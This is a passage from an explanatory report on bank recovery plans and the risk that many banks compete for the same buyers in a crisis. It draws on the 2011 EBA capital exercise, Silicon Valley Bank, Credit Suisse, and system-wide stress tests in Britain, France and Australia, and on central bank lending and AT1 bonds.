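The EBA had asked banks to reach the target without reducing lending to the economy, and concluded that they had largely done so. By its count, measures that reduced lending lowered the 27 banks' risk-weighted assets by €42.9 billion, or 0.87 per cent. Most of this reduction came from a few banks that had agreed to shrink in return for state aid.

*Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk 2018) reaches a very different conclusion. In each country, the EBA had started with the largest bank and worked down until it had covered half of the banking sector, so a bank could be in the exercise in one country when a bank of the same size elsewhere was not. Mosk and three other economists compared these two groups to estimate the target's effect.

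The banks in the exercise raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison banks did. Core capital grew by 19 per cent in both groups, so the target did not lead the banks in the exercise to raise additional capital. Instead, they reduced their risk-weighted assets, mainly by lending less to companies and households.

Companies might have wanted fewer loans in a recession anyway, so the economists compared how different banks treated the same company. Banks in the exercise cut their supply of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, by 17 percentage points relative to other banks. Companies that had depended heavily on these banks had investment growth 6 percentage points lower, and sales growth 5 points lower, than less dependent companies. Unlisted companies accounted for this result, probably because they had fewer other sources of money.

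The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the EBA counted only the lending cuts that banks had included in their capital plans. In February it had acknowledged that banks were already lending less as they restructured, and that the plans did not include these cuts. Mosk and his colleagues measured the change in lending whatever the banks called it. Their study is better evidence of what the target caused because it used a comparison group.

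Even the higher capital ratios partly reflected accounting. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2024) found that the average bank in the exercise raised its ratio by 2.02 percentage points between 2010 and 2012. Smaller regulatory deductions supplied 0.80 points, lower risk-weighted assets 0.61 and additional book equity only 0.60. Book equity includes retained profits, so new money from investors explains less than a third of the improvement. National authorities helped banks raise their ratios, for example by turning certain tax assets into government-guaranteed credits. The price of insurance against default changed no differently for these banks than for the comparison banks, so investors apparently did not think the exercise had made the participating banks safer.

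These studies don't show that investors turned the banks away. According to Mosk and his colleagues, a likely reason banks shrank instead of raising capital is debt overhang, in which new capital mainly benefits creditors. Banks with more subordinated debt were more likely to shrink. A bank that shrinks for this reason may have been able to raise capital but chose not to. For a recovery plan, this matters as much as a closed market, because the option raises no capital either way.

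The banks had that choice because their target was a ratio. Suppose a bank has capital of 7 and risk-weighted assets of 100, and its supervisor wants a ratio of 9 per cent. The bank can raise 2 from investors, or it can cut its risk-weighted assets to about 78. If the supervisor instead tells it to raise 2, cutting loans doesn't help it meet the target. Mosk recommends setting an amount of capital to raise, as SCAP did, to reduce the incentive to shrink. This would protect borrowers, but it would also send more banks to investors at the same time. The American banks could all seek capital at once in 2009 with a government ready to supply whatever investors did not.

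### Markets that closed for weeks in 2020

The pandemic briefly closed some of the markets where banks raise money. In March 2020, European banks sold very few unsecured bonds, which have no collateral behind them. Large American banks were issuing bonds again before the end of the month, and European banks followed in April. The market for the riskiest European bank bonds, which count as capital, stayed shut from late February until May, when Bank of Ireland reopened it with a €675 million issue.

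The shock itself closed the markets. Investors wanted cash and could not tell how many borrowers would default, so they would probably have refused to buy even if only one bank had been selling bonds. Central banks offered cheap funding and bought bonds on a huge scale, which is one reason the markets reopened so quickly. This support also meant that many banks didn't need to sell bonds in the weeks when selling was hardest.

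The ECB's calculation for that year removed wholesale funding, share issues and disposals from banks' plans. It was much harsher than what happened in the bond market, because it assumed that banks would go without wholesale funding for six months, and most were able to borrow again within a few weeks. Even a three-week closure, however, would cause a bank to fail if it had only two weeks' cash.

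The spring of 2020 barely tested share issues and disposals. Most large banks entered the pandemic with plenty of capital and few tried to sell shares, so nobody learned whether investors would have bought them. The pandemic therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the ECB's figure of 60 per cent.

### Silicon Valley Bank's sale and failed share issue

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) successfully carried out one recovery option but still failed within two days. It was an American bank with about $209 billion in assets, and many of its customers were young technology companies. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

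On 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to issue $2.25 billion of shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. Goldman Sachs had bought the bonds. The plan was sound on paper, because the new shares would have covered the loss with about $0.45 billion left over.

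Depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress. They withdrew about $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, together about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. The share issue never took place, and regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March. Even if investors had bought every share, the $2.25 billion raised would have covered less than 2 per cent of the money depositors withdrew or requested.

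Selling more bonds could have forced SVB to recognise a loss almost as large as its equity. It had already sold nearly all the bonds it could sell freely and had classified the rest as held to maturity, which allowed it to value them at historical cost. A bank that sells part of such a portfolio must generally revalue all of it at market prices. At the end of 2022, the unrealised loss on these bonds was $15.2 billion before tax, and the bank's equity was $15.5 billion, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

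SVB also hurt itself by announcing its loss before it had found investors, which left it looking for them while its depositors were reading about the loss. People interviewed by the Federal Reserve's inspector general thought that SVB should have announced a completed share issue instead of a planned one. HBOS had survived a failed rights issue in 2008 because its underwriters had already committed to buy any unsold shares. SVB had also not fully tested its plan for raising cash. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* adds that the bank had failed its own liquidity stress tests.

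Crowding explains little of this. SVB found a buyer for its bonds, and there is no sign that other large banks were competing for the investors it wanted. Higher interest rates were a common cause, because they reduced the value of bonds at many banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a Fed report in June 2022 listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital, and SVB was larger than any bank ranked above it.

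But SVB was also unusually fragile. About 94 per cent of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover fully, compared with an average of 41 per cent at other large American banks. Securities made up 55 per cent of its assets, against 25 per cent at the others. Its CET1 capital ratio was 12 per cent, two percentage points higher than theirs, so an indicator based on capital would have given no warning. On 1 March, only one of the 24 share analysts who covered the company recommended selling.

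### What happened to similar banks

Regulators closed Signature Bank on 12 March. The same day, the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at both failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offered to lend against bonds at their face value. Other banks with similar losses could now borrow against their bonds instead of selling them, so the episode doesn't show whether a dozen banks could have sold bonds and shares in the same week, though a dozen or more might otherwise have had to try.

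Some banks needed private help anyway. On 16 March, eleven large banks deposited $30 billion at First Republic, a Californian bank that was also losing deposits. First Republic failed on 1 May, and JPMorgan Chase bought most of it. In July, PacWest, another bank that had lost deposits, agreed to merge with Banc of California in a deal that included $400 million of new capital from two private equity firms. PacWest found these investors four months after the panic, and it survived until then partly by borrowing from the Federal Reserve.

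### Credit Suisse and the options it didn't use

Credit Suisse had much more time than SVB and a long list of options. The fullest account is *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), by the bank's supervisor, FINMA. FINMA was also defending its own record, but it describes the bank's options in more detail than most supervisors publish.

The bank had raised more than CHF 20 billion from investors in six issues since 2011. Each issue replaced lost capital or funded another change of strategy, and FINMA thought the repeated issues had eroded confidence in the bank's future. A past success in raising capital, which the EBA encourages banks to cite as evidence, can therefore also make the next attempt harder.

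The Swiss regulator FINMA asked Credit Suisse for concrete emergency measures in April 2022 because the bank kept losing money. In October, rumours on social media set off a run. Clients withdrew CHF 138 billion of their roughly CHF 370 billion in deposits in the last quarter of the year. The table shows what happened to the main recovery options.

| Option | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Issuing shares | Raised CHF 4 billion in late 2022; Saudi National Bank became the largest shareholder with 9.9% |
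| Selling parts of the investment bank | Prices were far below those in the recovery plan |
| Selling parts of wealth management, or floating part of the Swiss bank | Managers refused because it would have affected their core strategy |
| Selling assets and stopping new business to save cash | Managers did little of this |
| Emergency loans from the central bank | Managers rejected them in October 2022 for fear of stigma; the bank took them in March 2023 |
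| Selling the whole group | Not in the recovery plan; FINMA pressed for preparations from autumn 2022 |

The share issue succeeded but was too small to change much. The bank lost about CHF 4 billion in the third quarter and CHF 7.3 billion over the year. It considered a substantially larger issue unfeasible because its share price was so low, and asked FINMA to relax its requirements instead.

Low sale prices did further harm because of how the group was organised. The parent bank valued its foreign subsidiaries in its accounts according to their prospects, so when the bank planned to shrink or sell parts of them, it had to write down those values, which reduced the parent's capital. The group as a whole looked well capitalised, with a CET1 ratio of 14.1 per cent at the end of 2022, but the parent had much less room to sell at a loss. FINMA had criticised the recovery plan for describing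 the effects of each option only at group level.

Several of the other options failed because managers would not use them. They reasonably worried about bad publicity and future profits. Selling part of the wealth management business would have given up some of Credit Suisse's best prospects. But a recovery plan that counts on such a sale is wrong if the managers will never agree to it, and a supervisor who checks only the price and the timetable won't notice. FINMA had approved the plan, and it gave the bank its top rating, green, for the state of its recovery planning at the end of 2022, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says* (2023). FINMA has since said that it will pay more attention to whether banks can carry out their options and may become stricter about approving plans.

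Banks, including Credit Suisse, could still raise money in the markets during most of this period. Credit Suisse sold almost CHF 4 billion of long-term bonds in January 2023. Then the American bank failures unsettled investors everywhere, and on 15 March the press reported that Saudi National Bank had ruled out putting in more money. Credit Suisse's shares fell by 30 per cent that day. Clients withdrew almost CHF 45 billion between 13 and 17 March, and the bank would have become insolvent at midday on 17 March without further loans from the Swiss National Bank.

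The American failures were a shock to all banks, but Credit Suisse was the only large European bank that collapsed. Distrust of Credit Suisse, built up over years of losses and scandals, therefore explains more of its collapse than the shock does. FINMA does not describe other banks competing for the same buyers, so the case is not evidence of crowding. If anything, it shows how poorly recovery options can work for a large bank even with almost no competition for buyers.

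UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse on 19 March for CHF 3 billion, less than investors had paid for new shares four months earlier. The Swiss authorities supported the sale with loans and guarantees. UBS could examine the books within five days only because Credit Suisse had already set up a data room, after repeated demands from FINMA. FINMA had regarded UBS as the only realistic Swiss buyer for an emergency sale, and UBS was healthy enough to go ahead. If a shock had weakened both banks, this last option would have had no buyer.

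## What system-wide exercises show about conflicting plans

Past crises provide little direct evidence of crowding, partly because nobody recorded what each firm planned to do before it learned what the others were doing. An authority can collect this information in advance. It gives many firms the same scenario, asks each what it would sell, borrow or buy, and adds up the answers. In a second round, it tells the firms how their combined actions would affect prices and funding, and asks whether they would change their plans.

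Suppose the ten banks from the opening example joined such an exercise with the insurer they all hoped to sell to. In the first round, the banks would report ten planned sales and the insurer one planned purchase. In the second, each bank would learn that it probably couldn't rely on the sale. The exercises so far have mostly covered bonds and short-term loans rather than subsidiaries, but they test for the same kind of conflict.

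### Britain's first exercise

The Bank of England (2024) ran the first exercise of this kind, which it calls a system-wide exploratory scenario. The first round began in November 2023, and the final report came out a year later. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. Together, they accounted for more than 60 per cent of trading in gilts (British government bonds).

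The scenario lasted ten business days. After a geopolitical shock, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, almost as much as in the 2022 gilt crisis. The extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, about as much as in March 2020. A mid-sized hedge fund also defaulted.

Funds and insurers then had to meet about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral when an investment made with borrowed money or derivatives loses value. They met most of these by pledging bonds they already owned. The conflicts arose when they tried to borrow more or rebuild their reserves.

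### Loans that banks did not intend to make

Many funds raise cash through repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back. More than half of the fund managers in the exercise saw additional repo as a way to meet urgent needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. Banks were willing to renew almost all existing repo but would have increased it for fewer than a fifth of the funds and other clients in the exercise.

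The banks had enough money to lend, but they refused mainly because they feared borrowers might default. Each bank gave a separate answer for each client. A fund could therefore have been refused even if no other fund had asked, so this is mostly a common-cause failure. The exercise still revealed a conflict that neither side could have found from its own plans alone.

The refusals did little damage in this scenario because the funds needed only small amounts of extra repo and had other sources of cash. If they had started with smaller reserves, more of them would have had to sell bonds.

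### Corporate bonds with too few buyers

Crowding was much clearer in the market for sterling corporate bonds. Many British pension schemes invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to protect the schemes against changes in interest rates. After taking losses, these funds asked the schemes for £16.5 billion of new capital. Many schemes had agreed in advance which assets they would sell to raise the money, and these often included corporate bonds.

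Insurers, banks and other investors wanted to sell the same bonds. The table gives the orders for investment-grade bonds, rounded to the nearest £0.5 billion.

| Sellers | Orders to sell |
|---|---|
| Pension schemes and LDI funds | £4.0 billion |
| Insurers | £1.5 billion |
| Other investors in bond funds | £1.0 billion |
| Banks reducing their own risk | £1.0 billion |
| Total | £7.5 billion |

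Banks that trade these bonds for clients were willing to take on about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. On these figures, any one group of sellers could have found buyers if the others had not been selling, though the pension schemes would have used up almost all the capacity. Together, the sellers had about £3 billion of bonds that nobody would buy at the prices in the scenario.

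For the second round, the Bank of England lowered corporate bond prices further. Some insurers and pension schemes then began to buy, but sellers cut their orders by only about £0.2 billion, and about £2 billion remained unsold. Most of the pension schemes kept selling because they needed cash and, unlike a bank trying to raise its capital ratio, had no break-even price.

Other investors said they would buy, but over weeks or months. They held little spare cash and wanted to be sure prices had stopped falling. Some also needed repo to finance their purchases, so the banks' reluctance to lend would have worsened the shortage of buyers.

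The main danger in this market was that firms would be unable to raise cash there for a while. The exercise did not produce a spiral of falling prices and further forced sales.

### A narrow escape in government bonds

Funds and other non-bank investors wanted to sell about £4.7 billion of gilts. Hedge funds bought £0.9 billion, banks bought £2.2 billion for their own purposes, and banks' trading desks bought most of the rest.

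These sales used up 70 per cent of what the trading desks would hold without charging more for the risk. Another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest. Banks also relied on derivatives to protect themselves against further price falls. If derivatives markets had deteriorated severely, the same sales would have amounted to 130 per cent of the desks' capacity. For comparison, pension schemes and LDI funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks in 2022.

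The result also depended on the exercise's starting date, October 2023. Hedge funds were then net lenders in the gilt repo market, but a year later they were borrowing about £50 billion. The Bank of England estimated that if banks cut their lending to hedge funds in this market by 10 per cent, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, which would have exhausted the trading desks' capacity. According to the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, hedge funds' net repo borrowing has fallen somewhat since July, but their leverage is still high by historical standards.

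Supervisors would find a similar problem in recovery plans. Two banks' plans may be compatible when they are written but conflict a year later, because a buyer has since borrowed more or spent its money.

### France tests a shock without extra public help

France's exercise covers the country's largest banks, nine insurance groups and ten asset management groups. The *System-Wide Stress Test Interim Report* (2026) from ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, describes a market shock so severe that it would occur in only about one in 500 two-week periods. In this scenario, European shares fall by 31 per cent in three days and then partly recover.

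Firms had to assume that governments and central banks would offer no extraordinary support, though existing central bank facilities stayed open. This is an advantage over the evidence from 2009 and 2020, because public support in those years makes it hard to tell what private investors would have done alone.

In the first round, each firm reported what it would sell, when, why and, in some cases, to whom. The authorities compared the total sales with how much each market could absorb. The second round began in June 2026, with constraints based on the selling pressure in the first, according to ACPR's *Why conduct an exercise covering the entire financial system?* The authorities planned to publish the results by the end of the year.

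ACPR justifies the second round with the results of a 2024 test by the EU's insurance authority. Every insurer could meet its own need for cash, but in one scenario they did so by selling a combined €306 billion of assets in a quarter, when they would normally have bought €93 billion. The sales amounted to only about 4 per cent of bond trading in the European Economic Area, so the total doesn't prove that the plans would have failed. But bond sellers who counted on insurers as buyers would have found them selling too.

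### Australian pension funds and new bank shares

The exercise most relevant to banks' capital took place in Australia. *System Risk Stress Test* (2026), published in June by APRA, the country's financial regulator, covered the four largest banks and six large pension funds. Australian pension funds already own about 40 per cent of the banks' shares and a similar proportion of their domestic short-term debt.

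In the first part of the scenario, each bank suffered a run by large depositors. On average, banks and pension funds both estimated that the funds would withdraw about 30 per cent of their deposits within two months. But some funds would have withdrawn less than 10 per cent from their main bank, and others more than half. A bank that planned for the average could therefore have been badly wrong about its own depositors. Each bank assumed that it alone faced a run, so this part did not test crowding.

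Later in the scenario, a recession led the banks to seek large amounts of new capital. The pension funds were willing and able to buy new bank shares, even though their own members were withdrawing money. This is evidence that share issues can succeed in a common shock, because it comes from the investors who would have to buy the shares.

The Australian exercise is weaker evidence for countries without such large pension funds. The funds raised cash in the exercise mainly by selling listed shares, so they would have been buying new bank shares while selling other shares. They could do this because they had access to deep international markets. In a real crisis, their willingness to buy would also depend on the price of the bank shares and how much they trusted each bank.

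### The exercise on private markets

The Bank of England's second exercise concerns private equity and private credit, in which funds buy companies or lend to them outside public markets. The Bank says more than 40 firms are taking part, including 17 managers of such funds and 11 banks. It wants to know whether these firms would keep financing British companies in a downturn.

The scenario phase began on 19 June 2026. It covers a five-year global recession, according to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026) reports that, in the scenario, share prices fall by 35 per cent and the British economy shrinks by 4 per cent. The first round was in its final stages in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect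 on the Financial Sector* (2026). The final report is due in early 2027.

A five-year scenario is closer than the first exercise's ten days to the time a share issue or disposal takes, and the participants include possible buyers. A bank that hopes for a rescue like PacWest's needs to know whether private equity firms would still have money to invest in a recession. The exercise focuses on companies' access to finance, but it could provide some indirect evidence on this.

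Claims Journal also reports that officials are discussing whether the next exercise should cover turmoil caused by AI. One of their worries is that AI agents used in trading could respond to a shock in similar ways and sell together. They had not decided by October.

### Why ordinary stress tests miss these conflicts

An ordinary stress test measures how much capital each bank would lose in a recession. The EU's test generally assumes a static balance sheet, where banks replace maturing loans and debts with similar ones and don't shrink or restructure in response to the shock. The imaginary bank from the first section would have to report a CET1 ratio of 6.9 per cent after the loss. It couldn't count the sale of its asset management arm, which would raise the ratio to 10.7 per cent.

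The Bank of England's regular test of large banks gives them more freedom. A bank can propose management actions, such as cutting its dividend or selling a business, and the Bank of England decides which ones are realistic enough to count. If the Bank of England accepted the sale of the asset management arm at the full price, the imaginary bank could report the higher ratio.

Both approaches prevent banks from improving their results with implausible sales. The EU approach is stricter and makes banks easier to compare, but it leaves recovery options untested. It also omits the damage that banks would do to one another by selling assets or cutting credit. The British approach tests whether an action is plausible, but a bank doesn't learn from its own result which other firms were counting on the same buyer.

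In the French exercise, firms start with a static balance sheet and then report their management actions separately, so the authorities can distinguish the losses caused by the shock from those caused by firms' responses.

### How far to trust stated intentions

Firms in these exercises risk no money, so they may behave differently in a crisis. The Bank of England warns that banks might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis than they said they would be. Banks also said they would borrow £20 billion from the Bank of England's regular lending facilities. These facilities carry less stigma than the emergency loans that Credit Suisse refused in 2022, but banks can still be more willing to say they would borrow in an exercise than to borrow when the public can see it.

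Stated plans can also make a market look weaker than it is. Pension schemes in the British exercise expected to raise about £5 billion from funds that hold asset-backed securities, bonds backed by loans such as mortgages. The Bank of England saw a risk that the market for these securities would seize up, but that market reportedly coped reasonably well with similar selling pressure in September 2022.

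The conflicts are more reliable evidence than the amounts. If a fund expects a loan and every bank says it would refuse, at least one of them is wrong about what would happen. The banks might lend in a crisis after all, but the fund would be unwise to depend on it.

Another weakness is that the exercises don't include every relevant firm. Participation in the French exercise and the British one on private markets is voluntary. Most participants in the first British exercise were large firms, and the authorities had to estimate what smaller pension schemes would do. Smaller firms may fare worse than the results suggest, because most banks said they would prioritise their larger and preferred clients if they had to cut repo lending.

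### What it would take to run recovery plans together

In the British, French and Australian exercises, firms described how they would respond to a new scenario, and most of the actions concerned cash. The exercises did not run banks' actual recovery plans together, and neither did the ECB's and the EBA's published comparisons of those plans. A supervisor may have done so privately. The closest published example is the PRA's practice of adding up the share issues in different British banks' plans, which covers only one recovery option and does not include a second round.

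A joint run would need a common scenario and start date, because each bank now writes its own scenarios. For each option, the authority would need to know the amount, the timing, the lowest acceptable price and the likely buyers. In the French exercise, every participant has a standard identification code so that the authorities can match the two sides of a transaction. Supervisors could use the same method to count how many banks had named the same insurer.

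The buyers would have to take part too. Otherwise, the authority would know how many shares and subsidiaries were for sale but would have to guess how much money was available. Insurers, pension funds and foreign banks often have different supervisors, who would need an agreement to share data, as the three French authorities have.

Suppose ten banks each plan to raise 2 units of capital by issuing shares, and investors say they would buy 12 in total. In the second round, the authority tells the banks to count on 60 per cent of the planned amount, which leaves each of them 0.8 short. If they all sell company loans to cover the gap, the loan market becomes crowded instead, and the authority would need a third round to tell them so. Two rounds may be enough for a two-week shock, but recovery plans contain dozens of options that banks can substitute for one another.

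Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in the existing exercises. ACPR shares firms' answers only among the authorities and gives participants combined results, partly because disclosing a firm's view of another participant could damage their business relationship. In a small group, combined results may still reveal individual answers. If the authority announces that two banks plan to sell a custody business, each of the two may be able to guess who the other is. The authority could use broader categories, such as all financial subsidiaries, but banks would then learn less about which of their own options to replace.

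Supervisors also grade recovery plans, so a bank that expected a poor grade would have a reason to overstate what it could sell or how long it could wait for a buyer. The French authorities promised that their exercise would have no supervisory consequences for individual firms, so that firms would answer candidly. An authority testing recovery plans could likewise promise not to use the answers for grading. It could still tell all the banks which markets were overcrowded, and then judge in the next ordinary review whether they had changed their plans.

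A system-wide exercise would take too long to repeat every year. The first British one took about 17 months from launch to final report. Between full exercises, a supervisor could add up the figures already in banks' annual plans. The supervisor would then know how much banks intended to sell, but not what they would do after learning that the buyers had run out of money.

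## Options that do not depend on private buyers or investors

When potential buyers have run out of money, a bank must use recovery options that don't depend on them. It can cut costs, keep its profits and lend less. It can also borrow from the central bank, or rely on bonds it sold in calmer times that turn into capital in a crisis. Many banks can use most of these options at once without competing for the same investors' money.

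### Cost cuts and smaller loan books

ECB supervisors found that banks' timing estimates were most realistic for measures the banks control. Cost cuts are one such measure, but they save little. The imaginary bank saves 0.2, a tenth of the 2 it lost.

Lending less can achieve more, but the bank would have to let half of its remaining company loans run off to get its CET1 ratio back to 10 per cent without new capital. This would reduce its risk-weighted assets from 58 to 40.

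This option also depends on other lenders. A company whose bank won't renew a loan often repays it by borrowing elsewhere. If ten banks stop renewing loans in the same year, some companies will find no other lender and default. The break-even limit for loan sales, a loss of 6.9 per cent for this bank, applies here too. If loans worth 10 mature and the bank recovers only 9, its capital falls from 4 to 3 and its ratio to 6.3 per cent, so it would have done better to keep lending.

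Companies that survive may still invest less, as Mosk and his colleagues found after the European capital target of 2011. A supervisor therefore has two reasons to discount the benefit a bank claims from lending cuts in a system-wide scenario: the cuts may bring the bank less than it expects, and they harm the economy.

### The dividend restrictions of 2020

A bank can also keep last year's profit instead of paying it to shareholders. But if it cancels its dividend while its competitors pay theirs, investors may conclude that it is in trouble. *A new tool in the box* (Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023) cites evidence that banks tend to pay out more in a crisis to signal their strength. Each bank may therefore keep paying even though all of them would be safer if they stopped.

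On 27 March 2020, during the pandemic, the ECB recommended that all euro area banks pay no dividends and buy back no shares until at least 1 October, and in July it extended the period to 1 January 2021. Because the request went to every bank, a missing dividend revealed little about any one of them. According to the ECB (2021), the United States and Australia instead capped payouts, and Switzerland linked relief from capital rules to the amount a bank paid out.

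The large euro area banks had already paid €9.6 billion of the €37.2 billion in dividends they had planned, so the request covered up to €27.6 billion. The dividends that banks held back came to about 0.24 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. For the imaginary bank, the same percentage would add 0.14 of capital and raise its CET1 ratio from 6.9 to 7.1 per cent. By comparison, large banks had claimed in their 2017 plans that all their recovery options together would add 13 percentage points on average.

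Dautović and his co-authors compared banks that followed the recommendation, fully or partly, with banks that had not changed their plans. They used data on individual loans to separate the recommendation's effect from those of government guarantees and payment holidays. Banks that followed it increased their lending to companies by about 2.2 percentage points more than the others. The effect was stronger for small and medium-sized companies, and it had disappeared by the last quarter of 2020. They found no sign of riskier lending. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, so the estimate is less certain than one from a randomised trial.

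The extra lending helped the economy, but it also used some of the capital the banks had saved. If the imaginary bank lends another 2 to companies after saving its 0.14, its ratio returns to 6.9 per cent.

*Systemwide Dividend Restrictions*, by Ampudia, Muñoz and colleagues, finds that the recommendation mostly delayed dividends instead of cancelling them, and that the fall in bank share prices was moderate and temporary. A delay may be enough for a bank getting through one bad year, but it doesn't permanently replace lost capital. Dautović and co-authors warn that uncertainty about when restrictions will end can depress share prices and raise banks' funding costs. A long suspension could therefore make it harder for the same banks to issue shares.

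In 2020, banks could still hold back dividends from a profitable year, but after a year of heavy losses they might have none to hold back. If a supervisor has already stopped all dividends before a bank starts its recovery plan, the bank can't count the same money again.

### Borrowing from the central bank

A central bank creates the money it lends, so lending to one bank doesn't reduce what it can lend to others. Each bank can borrow only as much as its collateral allows. A bank can move bonds or loans into a special account at the central bank before it needs cash. The central bank values them and sets the haircut in advance, while the bank still owns them and earns the interest.

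Before March 2023, only about half of American deposit-taking institutions had an account at the discount window, the Federal Reserve's ordinary lending facility (Arseneau, Klee and colleagues, 2025, *The Federal Reserve’s Response to the 2023 Banking Turmoil*). When the Federal Reserve set up an emergency programme that month using the same systems, a bank with its documents and collateral ready could get cash in as little as 15 minutes, while other banks had more steps to complete. A pledge of securities usually takes effect the same day, but pledging loans is more complicated.

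Suppose the imaginary bank pledges mortgages worth 20, the central bank applies a haircut of 40 per cent, and the bank borrows 12 for three months. Its easily sold assets rise from 20 to 32, and its LCR from 125 to 200 per cent. But it also owes 12 more, so its capital is still 4 and its CET1 ratio is still 6.9 per cent. The loan lets the bank pay its depositors but doesn't make up for what it lost on its company loans.

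EU law requires a recovery plan to analyse how and when the bank could apply to use central bank facilities, and to identify the assets it could pledge as collateral. The plan must not assume extraordinary public financial support, such as government capital. A bank can estimate what it could borrow from an ordinary facility, because the central bank publishes the terms and lends against collateral, but government capital depends on a political decision during the crisis. If plans could include government capital, a bank could fill any gap by assuming that the government would pay.

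An ordinary facility can still provide less funding when a shock hits many banks at once. If interest rates rise sharply, every bank's bonds lose value, so each bank can borrow less against them just when its depositors are getting nervous.

### The Bank Term Funding Program

American banks had this problem in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. On 12 March, the Federal Reserve announced the Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP), which was lending by the next morning.

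| | Discount window | BTFP |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral | Many kinds of securities and loans | Government and agency bonds the bank owned on 12 March 2023 |
| Value of collateral | Market value less a haircut | Face value, no haircut |
| Longest loan | 90 days | One year |
| Interest rate | Top of the Federal Reserve's target range, and it could change during the loan | One-year market rate plus 0.1 percentage points, fixed |

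Suppose a bank has equity of 8 and bonds with a face value of 50 that would now sell for 40. If it sells them, the loss of 10 wipes out its equity. It could instead borrow 38 at the discount window, after a haircut of 5 per cent, or 50 from the Bank Term Funding Program (BTFP) without recognising any loss.

This goes beyond ordinary help with liquidity, because it spares the bank a loss that could have made it insolvent. But the help is temporary. The average interest rate on BTFP loans was about 5 per cent. If the bonds earn 2 per cent, the bank loses 1.5 a year and would use up its equity in a little over five years if nothing else changed. Because the bonds were worth less than the loan, the Federal Reserve took a claim on the borrower's other assets, and the Treasury provided $25 billion of protection against losses.

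In all, 1,804 institutions borrowed. By 24 March, outstanding loans from the BTFP and the discount window totalled more than $350 billion. The help went disproportionately to banks that needed it. According to *The 2023 Banking Turmoil and the Bank Term Funding Program* (2024), banks with especially large losses on their securities replaced 26 cents of every dollar of deposit outflows with BTFP loans, compared with an average of 7 cents.

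BTFP loans peaked at $168 billion in February 2024, long after the panic, but this peak is a poor measure of how much emergency funding banks needed. In late 2023, the BTFP rate fell below the rate that the Federal Reserve paid on banks' deposits, so a bank could borrow from the programme, leave the money at the Federal Reserve and make a profit. The Federal Reserve ended this in January 2024 by raising the minimum rate on new loans, and the programme stopped lending in March.

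Critics also objected to the programme's generous terms, especially lending the full face value of bonds that were worth less. The Federal Reserve's *Periodic Report* (2025) records no losses on the programme, no outstanding loans and about $9 billion in interest and other revenue.

Arseneau and his co-authors, who work at the Federal Reserve, conclude that the programme helped avert a potential systemic crisis. They acknowledge that the programme's effect is almost impossible to separate from that of the government's decision to protect all depositors at the two failed banks.

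### Bonds that turn into capital

Central bank loans can't replace lost capital, but a bank can arrange for new capital in advance by selling contingent convertible bonds. These pay interest in normal times. If a specified event called a trigger occurs, they either convert into shares or are written off, and the bank no longer has to repay them. The investors have already handed over their money, so ten banks can convert or write off their bonds in the same week without looking for buyers.

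Contracts usually include two triggers. One is a minimum CET1 ratio, often 5.125 or 7 per cent. The other is a "viability event", which typically occurs when the supervisor decides that the bank would otherwise fail or when the bank needs public support. Many of these bonds count as Additional Tier 1 (AT1) capital, which ranks just below CET1 in quality.

Suppose the imaginary bank's debts include 2 of AT1 bonds with a trigger of 7 per cent. When its ratio falls to 6.9 per cent, the bank writes off the bonds. This raises its CET1 capital from 4 to 6 and its ratio to 10.3 per cent, but brings in no cash. If the trigger were 5.125 per cent, the bank would not write off the bonds until it had lost about another 1.1.

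Credit Suisse had CHF 16.5 billion of AT1 bonds, but they did not help it recover. Depositors were withdrawing their money while its CET1 ratio was about 14 per cent, far above any usual trigger for writing off or converting such bonds. On 19 March 2023, the day UBS agreed to buy the bank, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all the bonds. The write-off strengthened the balance sheet that UBS was taking over, but it was part of a state-backed rescue.

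The order's legality is still in dispute. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public measures had only secured its liquidity. The court also found that the order lacked a sufficient basis in Swiss law, and revoked it. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal, describing the write-off as part of a package that needed extraordinary state support. The Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling during the appeal, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Lindemann Law, a Swiss law firm.

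The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The Supreme Court had just upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses and criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. The ruling may encourage FINMA, but bondholders' property and bankers' bonuses raise different legal questions.

If the lower court's reasoning stands, a run can destroy a bank without setting off the contractual trigger, even when the state has to supply emergency cash. A recovery plan should therefore count on these bonds only in scenarios where losses would push the CET1 ratio below the trigger. Even then, many write-offs at once could scare investors away from other banks' AT1 bonds, so banks would compete for scarce investors later, when they tried to replace the written-off bonds.

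### Whether plans should admit the need for public support

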